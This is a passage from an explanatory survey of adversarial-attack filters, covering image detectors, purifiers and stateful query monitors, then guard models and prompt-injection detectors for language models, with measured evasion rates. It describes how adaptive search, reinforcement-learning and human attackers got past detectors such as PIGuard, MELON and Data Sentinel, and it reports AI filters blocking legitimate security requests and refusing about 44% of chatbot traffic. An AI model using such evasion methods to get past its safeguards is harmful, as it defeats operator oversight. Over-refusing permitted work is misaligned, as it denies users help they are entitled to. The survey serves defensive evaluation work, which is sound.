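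They proposed two alternatives. In the selective attack, each step works on only one model. If the classifier does not yet give the chosen wrong label, the step tries to fool the classifier, and otherwise it tries to calm the filter. But the two goals often pull in nearly opposite directions, so that each step undoes the last one. The orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other model:

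s = a − ( (a·b) / (b·b) ) · b

Here a is the direction that best fools the classifier, b is the direction that most lowers the filter's suspicion score, and s is the step the attacker takes.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Then a·b = −1, so a step along a would make the filter more likely to flag the image. The formula gives s = (1.5, 1.5). Since s·b = 0, a small step along s leaves the filter's score almost unchanged. It still makes 90% of the original progress against the classifier, since s·a is 4.5 and a·a is 5. The attack recalculates s at every step, so it applies the sceptics' linear example each time.

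Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four filters.

- The honeypot filter plants hidden patterns in the classifier during training. Attack programs tend to find these patterns, and the filter recognises the activations they produce.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The sensitivity filter compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed copy of the image.
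- The steganalysis filter looks for unnatural differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives the success rates for changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, about 2.5/255. An attack counts as successful if the classifier gives the chosen wrong label and the filter accepts the image.

| Filter | Success reported by designers | New attack, 5% false alarms | New attack, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
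| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With changes of up to 8/255, the attack succeeded every time against all four filters at a 5% false alarm rate. The last column shows that a stricter threshold would not have helped, since a filter that rejects half of all natural images is unusable. The attacks took a few minutes on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet.

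The steganalysis result is slightly weaker evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that filter with a different final classifier. The choice of attack also mattered. Against dense layer analysis, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%, so testing with only the orthogonal attack would have made the filter look much more robust than it was.

### Filters for unfamiliar images

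In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two out-of-distribution detectors on unfamiliar images that they had altered until the classifier gave a chosen label. The detectors caught close to 85% of unfamiliar images before the changes but missed up to 99.8% afterwards.

Both detectors rely on the classifier's confidence, which is usually lower for unfamiliar images. In one set of examples, average confidence was 53% before the attack and 100% afterwards, when the classifier labelled every image "cat". Making the classifier confident in the wrong answer also got the images past the detector, so the attacker did not have to balance two goals. Sehwag and colleagues used similar attacks to evade both MagNet and feature squeezing close to 100% of the time.

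Newer detectors have the same weakness. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. The attacks targeted only the classifier, but just two detectors, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, were even partly robust. An adaptive attack, which also targets the detector, would presumably do at least as well.

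### Detectors of AI-generated images

The most recent large test, *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), studied three detectors that separate photographs from AI-generated images. Like MagNet, they rebuild each image and measure the error. A diffusion model usually rebuilds generated images more accurately than photographs, so a small error suggests a generated image. DIRE compares the pixels, LaRE² measures the error in a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE uses only the part of the model that compresses and decompresses images.

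Jiang and colleagues prepared each design for images from four generators, which gave twelve detectors, and tested each on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. Calculating a gradient through many denoising steps normally takes a lot of memory, but they used a method that keeps memory use constant however many steps there are. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all twelve detectors, which labelled almost every photograph as generated and almost every generated image as a photograph.

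A detector alone is an easier target than a filter and a classifier together, because the attacker has only one model to fool. The signal it detects is also faint. The attack on DIRE changed the pattern of reconstruction errors by about 90% of its original size, leaving little of the difference that the detector relies on.

Jiang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew neither the detector's design nor the generator used to train it, by building attacks against one detector and trying them on others. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such attackers can bypass unseen detectors. The attack does reliably make an unseen detector useless, but it doesn't reliably get a fake accepted, because the detectors reached 50% by putting nearly all images into one class. If that class is "photograph", nearly all generated images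 get through, but if it is "generated", the detector rejects nearly all images, including real photographs.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly finds that no defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

### How much filters raised the attacker's cost

The clearest measurements come from Carlini and Wagner's two studies, which compared the average L2 change an attack needed with and without each filter. The attacks in the table succeeded at least 98% of the time, and the attacker had full access to every filter except MagNet.

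| Filter | Images | Without filter | With filter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Feinman, dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Feinman, density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Feinman, dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 400% |

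Only Feinman's two filters made the attack much harder, and the changes to the images became noticeable only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the change was 1.1, less than two-thirds of the 1.74 that comes from shifting every colour value by a faint 8/255.

Carlini and Wagner thought randomness was the most promising direction because of the dropout result. Later attacks make it look less promising. The filters built by Roth and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues also used random noise, and Tramèr and colleagues evaded both completely within the perturbation limits the designers had set.

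A filter can also force an attacker to make more attempts. Carlini, in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability)* (2019), evaded a filter called AmI by repeatedly attacking the bare classifier until the filter accepted an image. This always worked, with a median of 25 attempts. The filter raised false alarms on 9.9% of ordinary images. An attacker with a copy of the filter would need only extra computing time, but one who had to try each image on a live service would typically set off 24 alarms before succeeding.

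## Can the filter be made robust?

After attackers broke the early filters, designers tried training filters on attacks against those filters, rewriting inputs instead of rejecting them, looking for patterns across many queries, and keeping part of the defence secret or random. Certified filters come with proofs, but the one described earlier reached only 32% at 16/255, so most designers rely on defences they can only test.

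### Training the filter on attacks against itself

Adversarial training teaches a classifier the right labels for attacked images, and the same method can train a filter. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, write the goal as

min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) ) ]

Here φ stands for the filter's weights and δ for the attacker's change to image x. L₁ is high when the classifier is wrong, and L₂ is high when the filter accepts the altered image. The inner maximum is the attacker's best choice of δ, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice of φ in response. In practice, a program alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting the filter to flag the altered images and accept the originals. The filter learns only from the evasions this program finds, so a weak attack in training leaves others uncorrected.

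In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tested whether enough rounds of this training would block every attack. They replaced the fixed rule in Roth and colleagues' noise-based filter with a small neural network. For each CIFAR-10 image, the network received the ten class scores and the average scores over 256 noisy copies. It caught 99.9% of ordinary attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

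They then designed a "mimicry" attack, which alters an image until its scores, with and without noise, match the average scores of natural images from the target class. Training the filter on mimicry images helped against that attack, but not against a new attack that also targeted the retrained filter. Finally, they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current filter and training it on 1,000 new adversarial images and 1,000 natural ones. The table shows the share of attacks each filter caught at a 5% false alarm rate.

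| Filter's training | Mimicry attack | New attack on that filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks only | 1.6% | – |
| Mimicry attacks | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of new attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Flagging images at random would have caught 5% of the adversarial ones, so the final filter was less likely to flag an adversarial image than a natural one. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that attackers can always find new images that evade the classifier and any detector. Their experiment supports only a narrower claim, because this filter received just 20 numbers per image and the attacker could imitate all of them.

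Lapid and colleagues' method, RADAR, gives the filter the whole image. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate full-sized network against the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with changes of up to 16/255. Before RADAR, the orthogonal and selective attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average at a 5% false alarm rate, and afterwards they succeeded at most 2% of the time.

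Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to doubt this result. On CIFAR-10, one of the protected classifiers had a 6% error rate on ordinary inputs, and no attack on it succeeded when the filter's false alarm rate was set to 5%. If those attacks were the worst possible, the classifier and filter together would have a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 89% at 16/255. By the theorem, that would imply a slow classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the best known classifier reaches 73.71%.

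The tests also suggest that the attacks were too weak. Their success rate generally fell as the perturbation budget grew, which can't happen with the best possible attack, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. Each step could move a colour value by 0.03, nearly half the whole budget, which is coarse for a search that has to get past two models. The attacker's loss also levelled off after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, but unhelpful gradients would have the same effect. RADAR stops the kinds of attack it was trained on, but someone still needs to try to break it with a different kind.

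### Training a filter for unfamiliar images

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies adversarial training to out-of-distribution detection. Its method, ALOE, trains a classifier on attacked images to label familiar ones correctly and to give every class the same probability for unfamiliar ones. The filter can then reject any image that the classifier labels with low confidence.

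Chen and colleagues considered attacks that make the filter accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one. An attacker could, for example, alter a stop sign so that the filter rejects it and a car fails to respond. In the tests, the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the best earlier detector missed 4% of unaltered unfamiliar images but 99% after changes of only 1/255. ALOE, combined with an existing detection method, missed 42% at 1/255 and 78% at 4/255. With traffic signs as the familiar data, it missed only 0.7% at 1/255 and 14% at 4/255. The attacks ran for only ten steps, so a longer search would probably raise all these miss rates.

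This training did not produce a filter for ordinary adversarial inputs. When an attack altered familiar CIFAR-10 images to fool a classifier, the ALOE filter flagged only about 9% of them. Chen and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, because a slightly altered picture of a dog still belongs to the familiar data.

### A text filter tested by people

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training on text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model to continue short stories by one sentence and trained a second model as a filter to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. If the filter rejected a sentence, the system generated another. An attacker could write any text, because there was no perturbation budget.

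The training data came from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the filter would accept.
- GPT-3, a language model, produced 12,514 paraphrases of those examples.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the filter's suspicion.

The researchers then measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a new failure.

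| Filter | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the filter, but better tools offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes against the trained filter, compared with 20 minutes for a contractor without the tool against the untrained one. Training made no measurable difference on randomly chosen stories, where about 0.002% to 0.003% of accepted sentences still contained an injury.

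Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), was more negative in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague wrote a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the continuation to be accepted. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, such as a vague reference to a past killing, so the filter had little training on blatant cases.

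Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter recognising telltale signs of the training attacks. The proposed remedy was to retrain after each of many small batches, so that contractors could not keep reusing one trick. Hosseini and colleagues' 25 rounds suggest that frequent retraining may not be enough, although their filter was much simpler. Ziegler also thought that the project's small models and other choices might explain the weak result, so the result does not show that text filters can't become robust.

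### Rewriting the input with a diffusion model

Purification avoids the decision to reject. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, first adds random noise to the incoming image:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise, and the number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. A diffusion model trained on natural images then removes the noise over many steps, and the classifier labels the result. The noise should hide the attacker's changes, and the model should replace them with natural detail. This fails if there is too little noise to disrupt the attack, or so much that what the picture shows changes.

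The noise alone cannot hide an attack. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 40/255 and an attack has shifted each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by 8/255. Each shift is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. But together the shifts have an L2 length of 8√3,072, or about 443, in units of 1/255, while the noise typically moves the picture by only about 40 in that direction. The attack's overall pattern therefore survives the noise. The defence works only if the diffusion model removes that pattern as unnatural, so an adaptive attacker looks for patterns that the model keeps.

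In its original evaluation, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attack that used an efficient method for estimating gradients. The best defences without diffusion models reached about 65% at the time. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a stronger attack and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%.

The first figure was too high partly because the attack is hard to run. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps can take more memory than a graphics processor has. *ADBM* (2024) describes a test that saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. The test also averages over many noise draws and runs for many steps. The choice of attack matters too, since Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that a plain many-step gradient attack was more effective against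 these purifiers than AutoAttack, the standard test for classifiers.

The shortcut used against rounding, which treats the defence as if it returned the image unchanged, also works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut works for blurring and JPEG compression because they change images little, whereas diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images. A tester who relies on the shortcut will overestimate the purifier's robustness.

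Some newer purifiers run gradient descent on the image, so an attacker needs the gradient of a process that already computes gradients. According to *TARO* (2026), common software leaves out part of this calculation by default, so a test can appear to give the attacker full access when it does not.

Even recent tests may overstate robustness, because stronger attacks are possible. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked purifiers that clean the web pages an AI agent sees. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages, with one restart, lowered accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. For text, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main diffusion purifiers, so their reported robustness may also be too high.

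### Does realistic output make a defence harder to attack?

An image compressor can also act as a purifier, because compressing an image and rebuilding it discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested whether it matters how realistic the rebuilt images look. Designers of modern compressors train them to minimise

file size + λ · distortion − β · realism

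Distortion is the distance between a rebuilt image and its original. Realism is high when the rebuilt images, as a group, have the same statistics as natural ones. A compressor with a high β invents plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, where a low-β compressor might leave a blur.

One compressor, CRDR, lets the user change β without switching models, so Räber and colleagues could compare realism levels directly. They attacked the compressor and classifier jointly, using exact gradients, on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy at 4/255.

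| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The realistic version was already 16 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, which explains part of its advantage. But it also kept 31% of its ordinary accuracy after 400 attack steps, compared with 17% for the other version.

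Räber and colleagues then asked whether realism merely hides the gradient. They compared an attack using the compressor's exact gradients with one using a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. If the second attack works much better, the compressor's own gradients are misleading. They also tested attackers who did not know about the compressor and targeted only the classifier. The table gives accuracy at 4/255 for four compressors.

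| Compressor | No attack | Attacker unaware of it | Attack through a copy | Attack with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5% | 59.5% | 24.0% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 35.9% |

Hyperprior looks almost immune to attacks that use its exact gradients, but attacks that use the copy reduce its accuracy to 1%. Replacing the exact gradients with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, so the gradients contained no useful information. For the two high-realism compressors, exact gradients worked better than the copy, which suggests that their gradients are useful to the attacker.

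The same study found that repeated compression only appeared to improve robustness. When the defender compressed each image with JPEG 50 times and the attacker calculated gradients through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9% at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 7.1% when the attacker used the gradients of a single round instead.

The realistic version of CRDR probably has some real robustness to small changes. At 4/255, doubling the attack from 200 to 400 steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so this attack had nearly converged. But the protection is modest and disappears quickly with larger changes, with accuracy after 400 steps at 6.5% for 8/255 and 1.3% for 16/255. At 16/255, an attack using a copy was also more effective than a ten-step attack with exact gradients, so the compressor partly hides its gradient.

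Räber and colleagues go further and suggest that realism gives the defender a fundamental advantage. In support, they tried an attack designed for compressors with adjustable realism. The attack takes its gradients from a different realism setting than the defender uses, and at 4/255 it lowered the realistic CRDR's accuracy only from 35.9% to 34.5%. This does not establish a fundamental advantage, because a small set of attacks can't rule out a better one. Räber and colleagues leave more effective attacks on realistic compressors to future work.

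More of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers, which also produce realistic images, comes from the difficulty of attacking them. Räber and colleagues attacked a nine-step version of Lee and Kim's purifier at 8/255, starting with 64 images that the system had classified correctly. Over the second half of the 100-step attack, it classified an average of 28% of them correctly. Allowing for its errors on unaltered images, they estimated its overall accuracy under attack at about 20%. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors, or one day per processor for every 16 images. That much computation is less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only one wrong answer than for a researcher who has to test thousands of images.

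### Watching the sequence of queries

An attacker without access to the model's parameters usually has to send many similar images and compare the answers. Each image may look normal, but the sequence does not. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a filter based on this in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It stores a short numerical summary of each query and calculates the new query's average distance from its k nearest predecessors:

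D(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖s(x) − s(xᵢ)‖

Here s(x) is the summary of image x, produced by a separate network trained so that small changes to an image change its summary little. A small D means the user has already sent many near-copies, so the filter raises an alarm.

The test relies on how attackers estimate gradients. If an attacker shifts each value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.001 to see how the answer changes, the new picture is only about 0.06 away from the old one in L2 distance. Unrelated photographs are normally much further apart, so a few dozen such queries stand out.

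If the filter keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can evade it by spreading queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020), by Li, Shan and colleagues, instead compares each query with those from all users, using compact fingerprints to keep the search fast. It detected all the query-based attacks in its tests, often after only a few queries, and rejected the matching queries, which stopped the attacks from finishing.

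Those attacks had not adjusted to the filter. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) tests one that does. The attacker first sends test queries and uses the filter's rejections to learn how different two images must be to avoid a match. It then spaces its queries at least that far apart and draws a new one whenever the filter rejects the last. Against several such defences, this raised success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% with a practical number of queries.

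Hiding the rejections, for example by returning a plausible answer and alerting a person, would remove that signal but could mislead ordinary users. Query histories also don't help against an attacker who builds the image on a substitute model and submits it once. They can raise false alarms when someone has a good reason to send near-copies, such as uploading frames from a video.

### Secrecy and randomness

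In Räber and colleagues' tests, hiding a defence's existence protected it much more than hiding its internal workings, especially when the defence was easy to imitate. JPEG compression kept accuracy at 65.7% when the attacker was unaware of it. Accuracy fell to 5.2% when the attacker could run the compressor but not calculate gradients through it, and trained a copy to estimate them. With the realistic version of CRDR, accuracy fell less, from 59.8% to 47.6%, because the copy was less useful for directing the attack.

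How long secrecy protects a filter depends on how soon attackers learn about the defence and how easily they can copy it. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet without access to its autoencoders, using similar ones they had trained themselves. Attackers can also learn something about a public service's filter from every rejection. Secrecy may still hold off a casual attacker for a long time, but a designer can't predict how long.

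Randomness is a longer-lasting defence because the defender can draw new random numbers for every input. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so making the gradient ten times more precise takes a hundred times as much computing. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) cites both randomness and memory limits as obstacles to testing purifiers.

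Random noise can make a filter harder to attack without making it secure. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* retested its attacks with 32 new noise draws, and the accuracy of three purifiers changed by no more than 2.6 percentage points. The attacks had found weaknesses that did not depend on particular random numbers. But averaging over the noise is not always enough to evade a filter. Hosseini and colleagues' neural-network version of Roth's filter still caught 93.5% of attacks that averaged over ten noisy copies, at one noise level and a 5% false alarm rate. The mimicry attack cut the detection rate to 1.6% by changing the objective, so the noise had not been the main obstacle.

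Randomness can also help an attacker who can retry, as with the random MNIST filter described earlier. In the attack on Lee and Kim's purifier, average accuracy on the 64 images was 28% in the later steps, but only 14% of the images had been classified correctly at every step.

### Gains and costs

The defences measure success differently, so their gains are not directly comparable, but their costs vary widely.

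| Defence | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Attack success fell from 84–99% to 0–2%, against the kinds of attack used in training | 5% false alarms; a 100-step attack through two networks for each training batch |
| ALOE on CIFAR-10 | Misses at 1/255 fell from 99% to 42% | 5% false alarms; ordinary accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9% |
| Redwood's text filter | Time to find a failure doubled | About 25% false alarms; thousands of human-written attacks |
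| Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | About 20% accuracy at 8/255 in a small test | Over 7,200 times the classifier's running time |
| CRDR, high realism | 19% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 8% at low realism | Ordinary accuracy fell from about 81% to 62%; four times the running time |

Lapid and colleagues say that RADAR avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy because it leaves the classifier unchanged. But users of the whole system would still lose the 5% of ordinary images that the filter rejects. ALOE also reduced ordinary accuracy more on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where it fell from 75.3% to 71.6%.

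False alarms do less harm when the system can try again. Redwood's filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human judges preferred the system's final output 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The generator wrote another sentence after each rejection, so false alarms mainly used extra computation. A system that filters photographs can't do this, because the user has only the photograph they sent.

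Making the classifier itself robust works better than purification. Räber and colleagues tested one robust ImageNet classifier that had 81.5% ordinary accuracy and 70.7% under attack at 4/255 without any compression. Adding CRDR reduced these figures to 80.1% and 66.8%, and it lowered accuracy for all eleven robust classifiers they tested. The researchers suggest that compression may discard features these classifiers rely on. Purification is therefore most useful for protecting an existing classifier that the operator can't retrain.

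## Filters in front of language models

Attackers have broken nearly every image filter they have studied. Companies that run chatbots still rely on filters, and some of these filters have withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks. Among text filters, a perplexity filter measures how natural a text looks, while a guard model checks whether it is malicious or harmful.

### The perplexity filter

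The perplexity filter is the text counterpart of PixelDefend. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects text whose perplexity is above a threshold, which the designer sets using ordinary text.

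A perplexity filter works against attacks that produce gibberish. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, adds a short string to a request and keeps swapping its tokens until the model complies. It picks tokens for their effect on the model, so the string usually makes no sense. Suppose a request has 40 tokens with a typical probability of 1/20 each, and the attack adds 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity rises from 20 to about 159, which a filter can easily detect.

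In a document of 2,000 ordinary tokens, the same string would raise the perplexity only to about 21. A filter for long texts therefore has to score short stretches separately. This causes more false alarms, because a genuine document may contain serial numbers or computer code that look just as improbable.

Fluent attacks pass the filter because a person or another language model can write an attack in ordinary prose with ordinary perplexity. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many of the texts that got past detectors in their tests were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user's instructions. So for text, the strong version of the manifold claim, that an attack must look unnatural to succeed, is false.

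### What a guard model judges

Guard models deal with both jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help, and prompt injections, in which a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page or email.

An altered panda is still a panda, so an image filter's mistakes are clear. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that are not in the text. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

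- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing working exploits, are dangerous but also part of security professionals' daily work.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

For the high-risk dual uses, a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in who is asking and with what authorisation. Two people can send identical requests, one to test their employer's network and the other to steal from it. A filter that uses only the text cannot classify both correctly, so the developer has to choose between blocking the legitimate request and allowing the harmful one. Anthropic blocks both, and also blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin".

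### How text changes the contest

A text attacker is not bound by a perturbation budget and can write anything. Without a distance limit, robust accuracy has no obvious meaning and Tramèr's theorem does not apply, so researchers cannot use the theorem to check whether a claim about a text filter is plausible.

Attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images, because swapping a single token may change the meaning completely. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. Experts still routinely beat programs at finding text attacks, whereas simple programs beat people at finding image attacks. This makes text attacks harder to mass-produce, but it also makes a failed attack less informative about the defence, because testers have no standard method as reliable as gradient descent is for images.

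Most attackers can reach a commercial model only through its public interface, so they cannot compute gradients through the filter. The operator can also ban accounts that repeatedly trigger it.

Finally, a jailbreak has to produce a useful answer, whereas an image attack only needs to produce a wrong label. Attackers often get past filters by making the model work with disguised text, which makes its answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak of this kind and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

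### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The broadest adaptive test of text defences is by Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose from four methods:

- Gradient attacks swap tokens, as GCG does.
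- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it for those that come closest to working.
- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and asks a language model to improve them.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Four of the twelve defences were separate detectors for prompt injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages or files that may contain planted instructions. The table shows the results of the search attack, which could make up to 800 queries per task. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

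| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack beat three of the detectors at least 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, which shows that testing only with fixed attacks can be misleading. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attacks.

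The first row matters as much as the others. Without any detector, the search attack succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. Switching models therefore reduced the attack's success by 25 percentage points, more than three of the four detectors did on Gemini. PIGuard reduced it by 29 points with Gemini and 26 with GPT-5 Mini, but the agent then completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that detectors would keep the little robustness they showed if their designers lowered the false alarm rate to a practical level. (Protect AI's 81% is not directly comparable with the 75% in the first row, because its tests left out some tasks.)

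The attack usually needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 queries without a detector, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker who needs 46 attempts might be banned before succeeding, but only if the detector flags most of the failures and the operator can trace them to one source. Tracing is harder for injections, because the planted text arrives through the victim's own account.

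Two other defences, MELON and Data Sentinel, were filters that relied on a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with knowledge of its design. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack got past Data Sentinel in every case.

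The remaining six defences reworded the model's instructions or retrained the model. In the main tests, attacks on them succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

The search attack received each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide from attackers. But it ran only once per task, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do better. The human contest supports this. Across the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75%, and the participants together in all of them. The participants were not told whether a defence was in place. These results are strong evidence that the detectors do not stop a persistent attacker.

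Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. They call detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence, and add that stacking more of them doesn't solve the underlying problem.

They left out "plan-then-execute" defences because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen tasks. In these systems, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot add new actions. This protection does not depend on a filter recognising the attack, but the agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

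### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for guard models comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language. It might allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on the results.

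The first version had one filter for prompts and another for answers. After each token, the answer filter estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off if the estimate got too high.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

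However, the prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The experiment shows that a filter can resist determined attackers if it is allowed to reject nearly half of its inputs, but no commercial service could accept that refusal rate.

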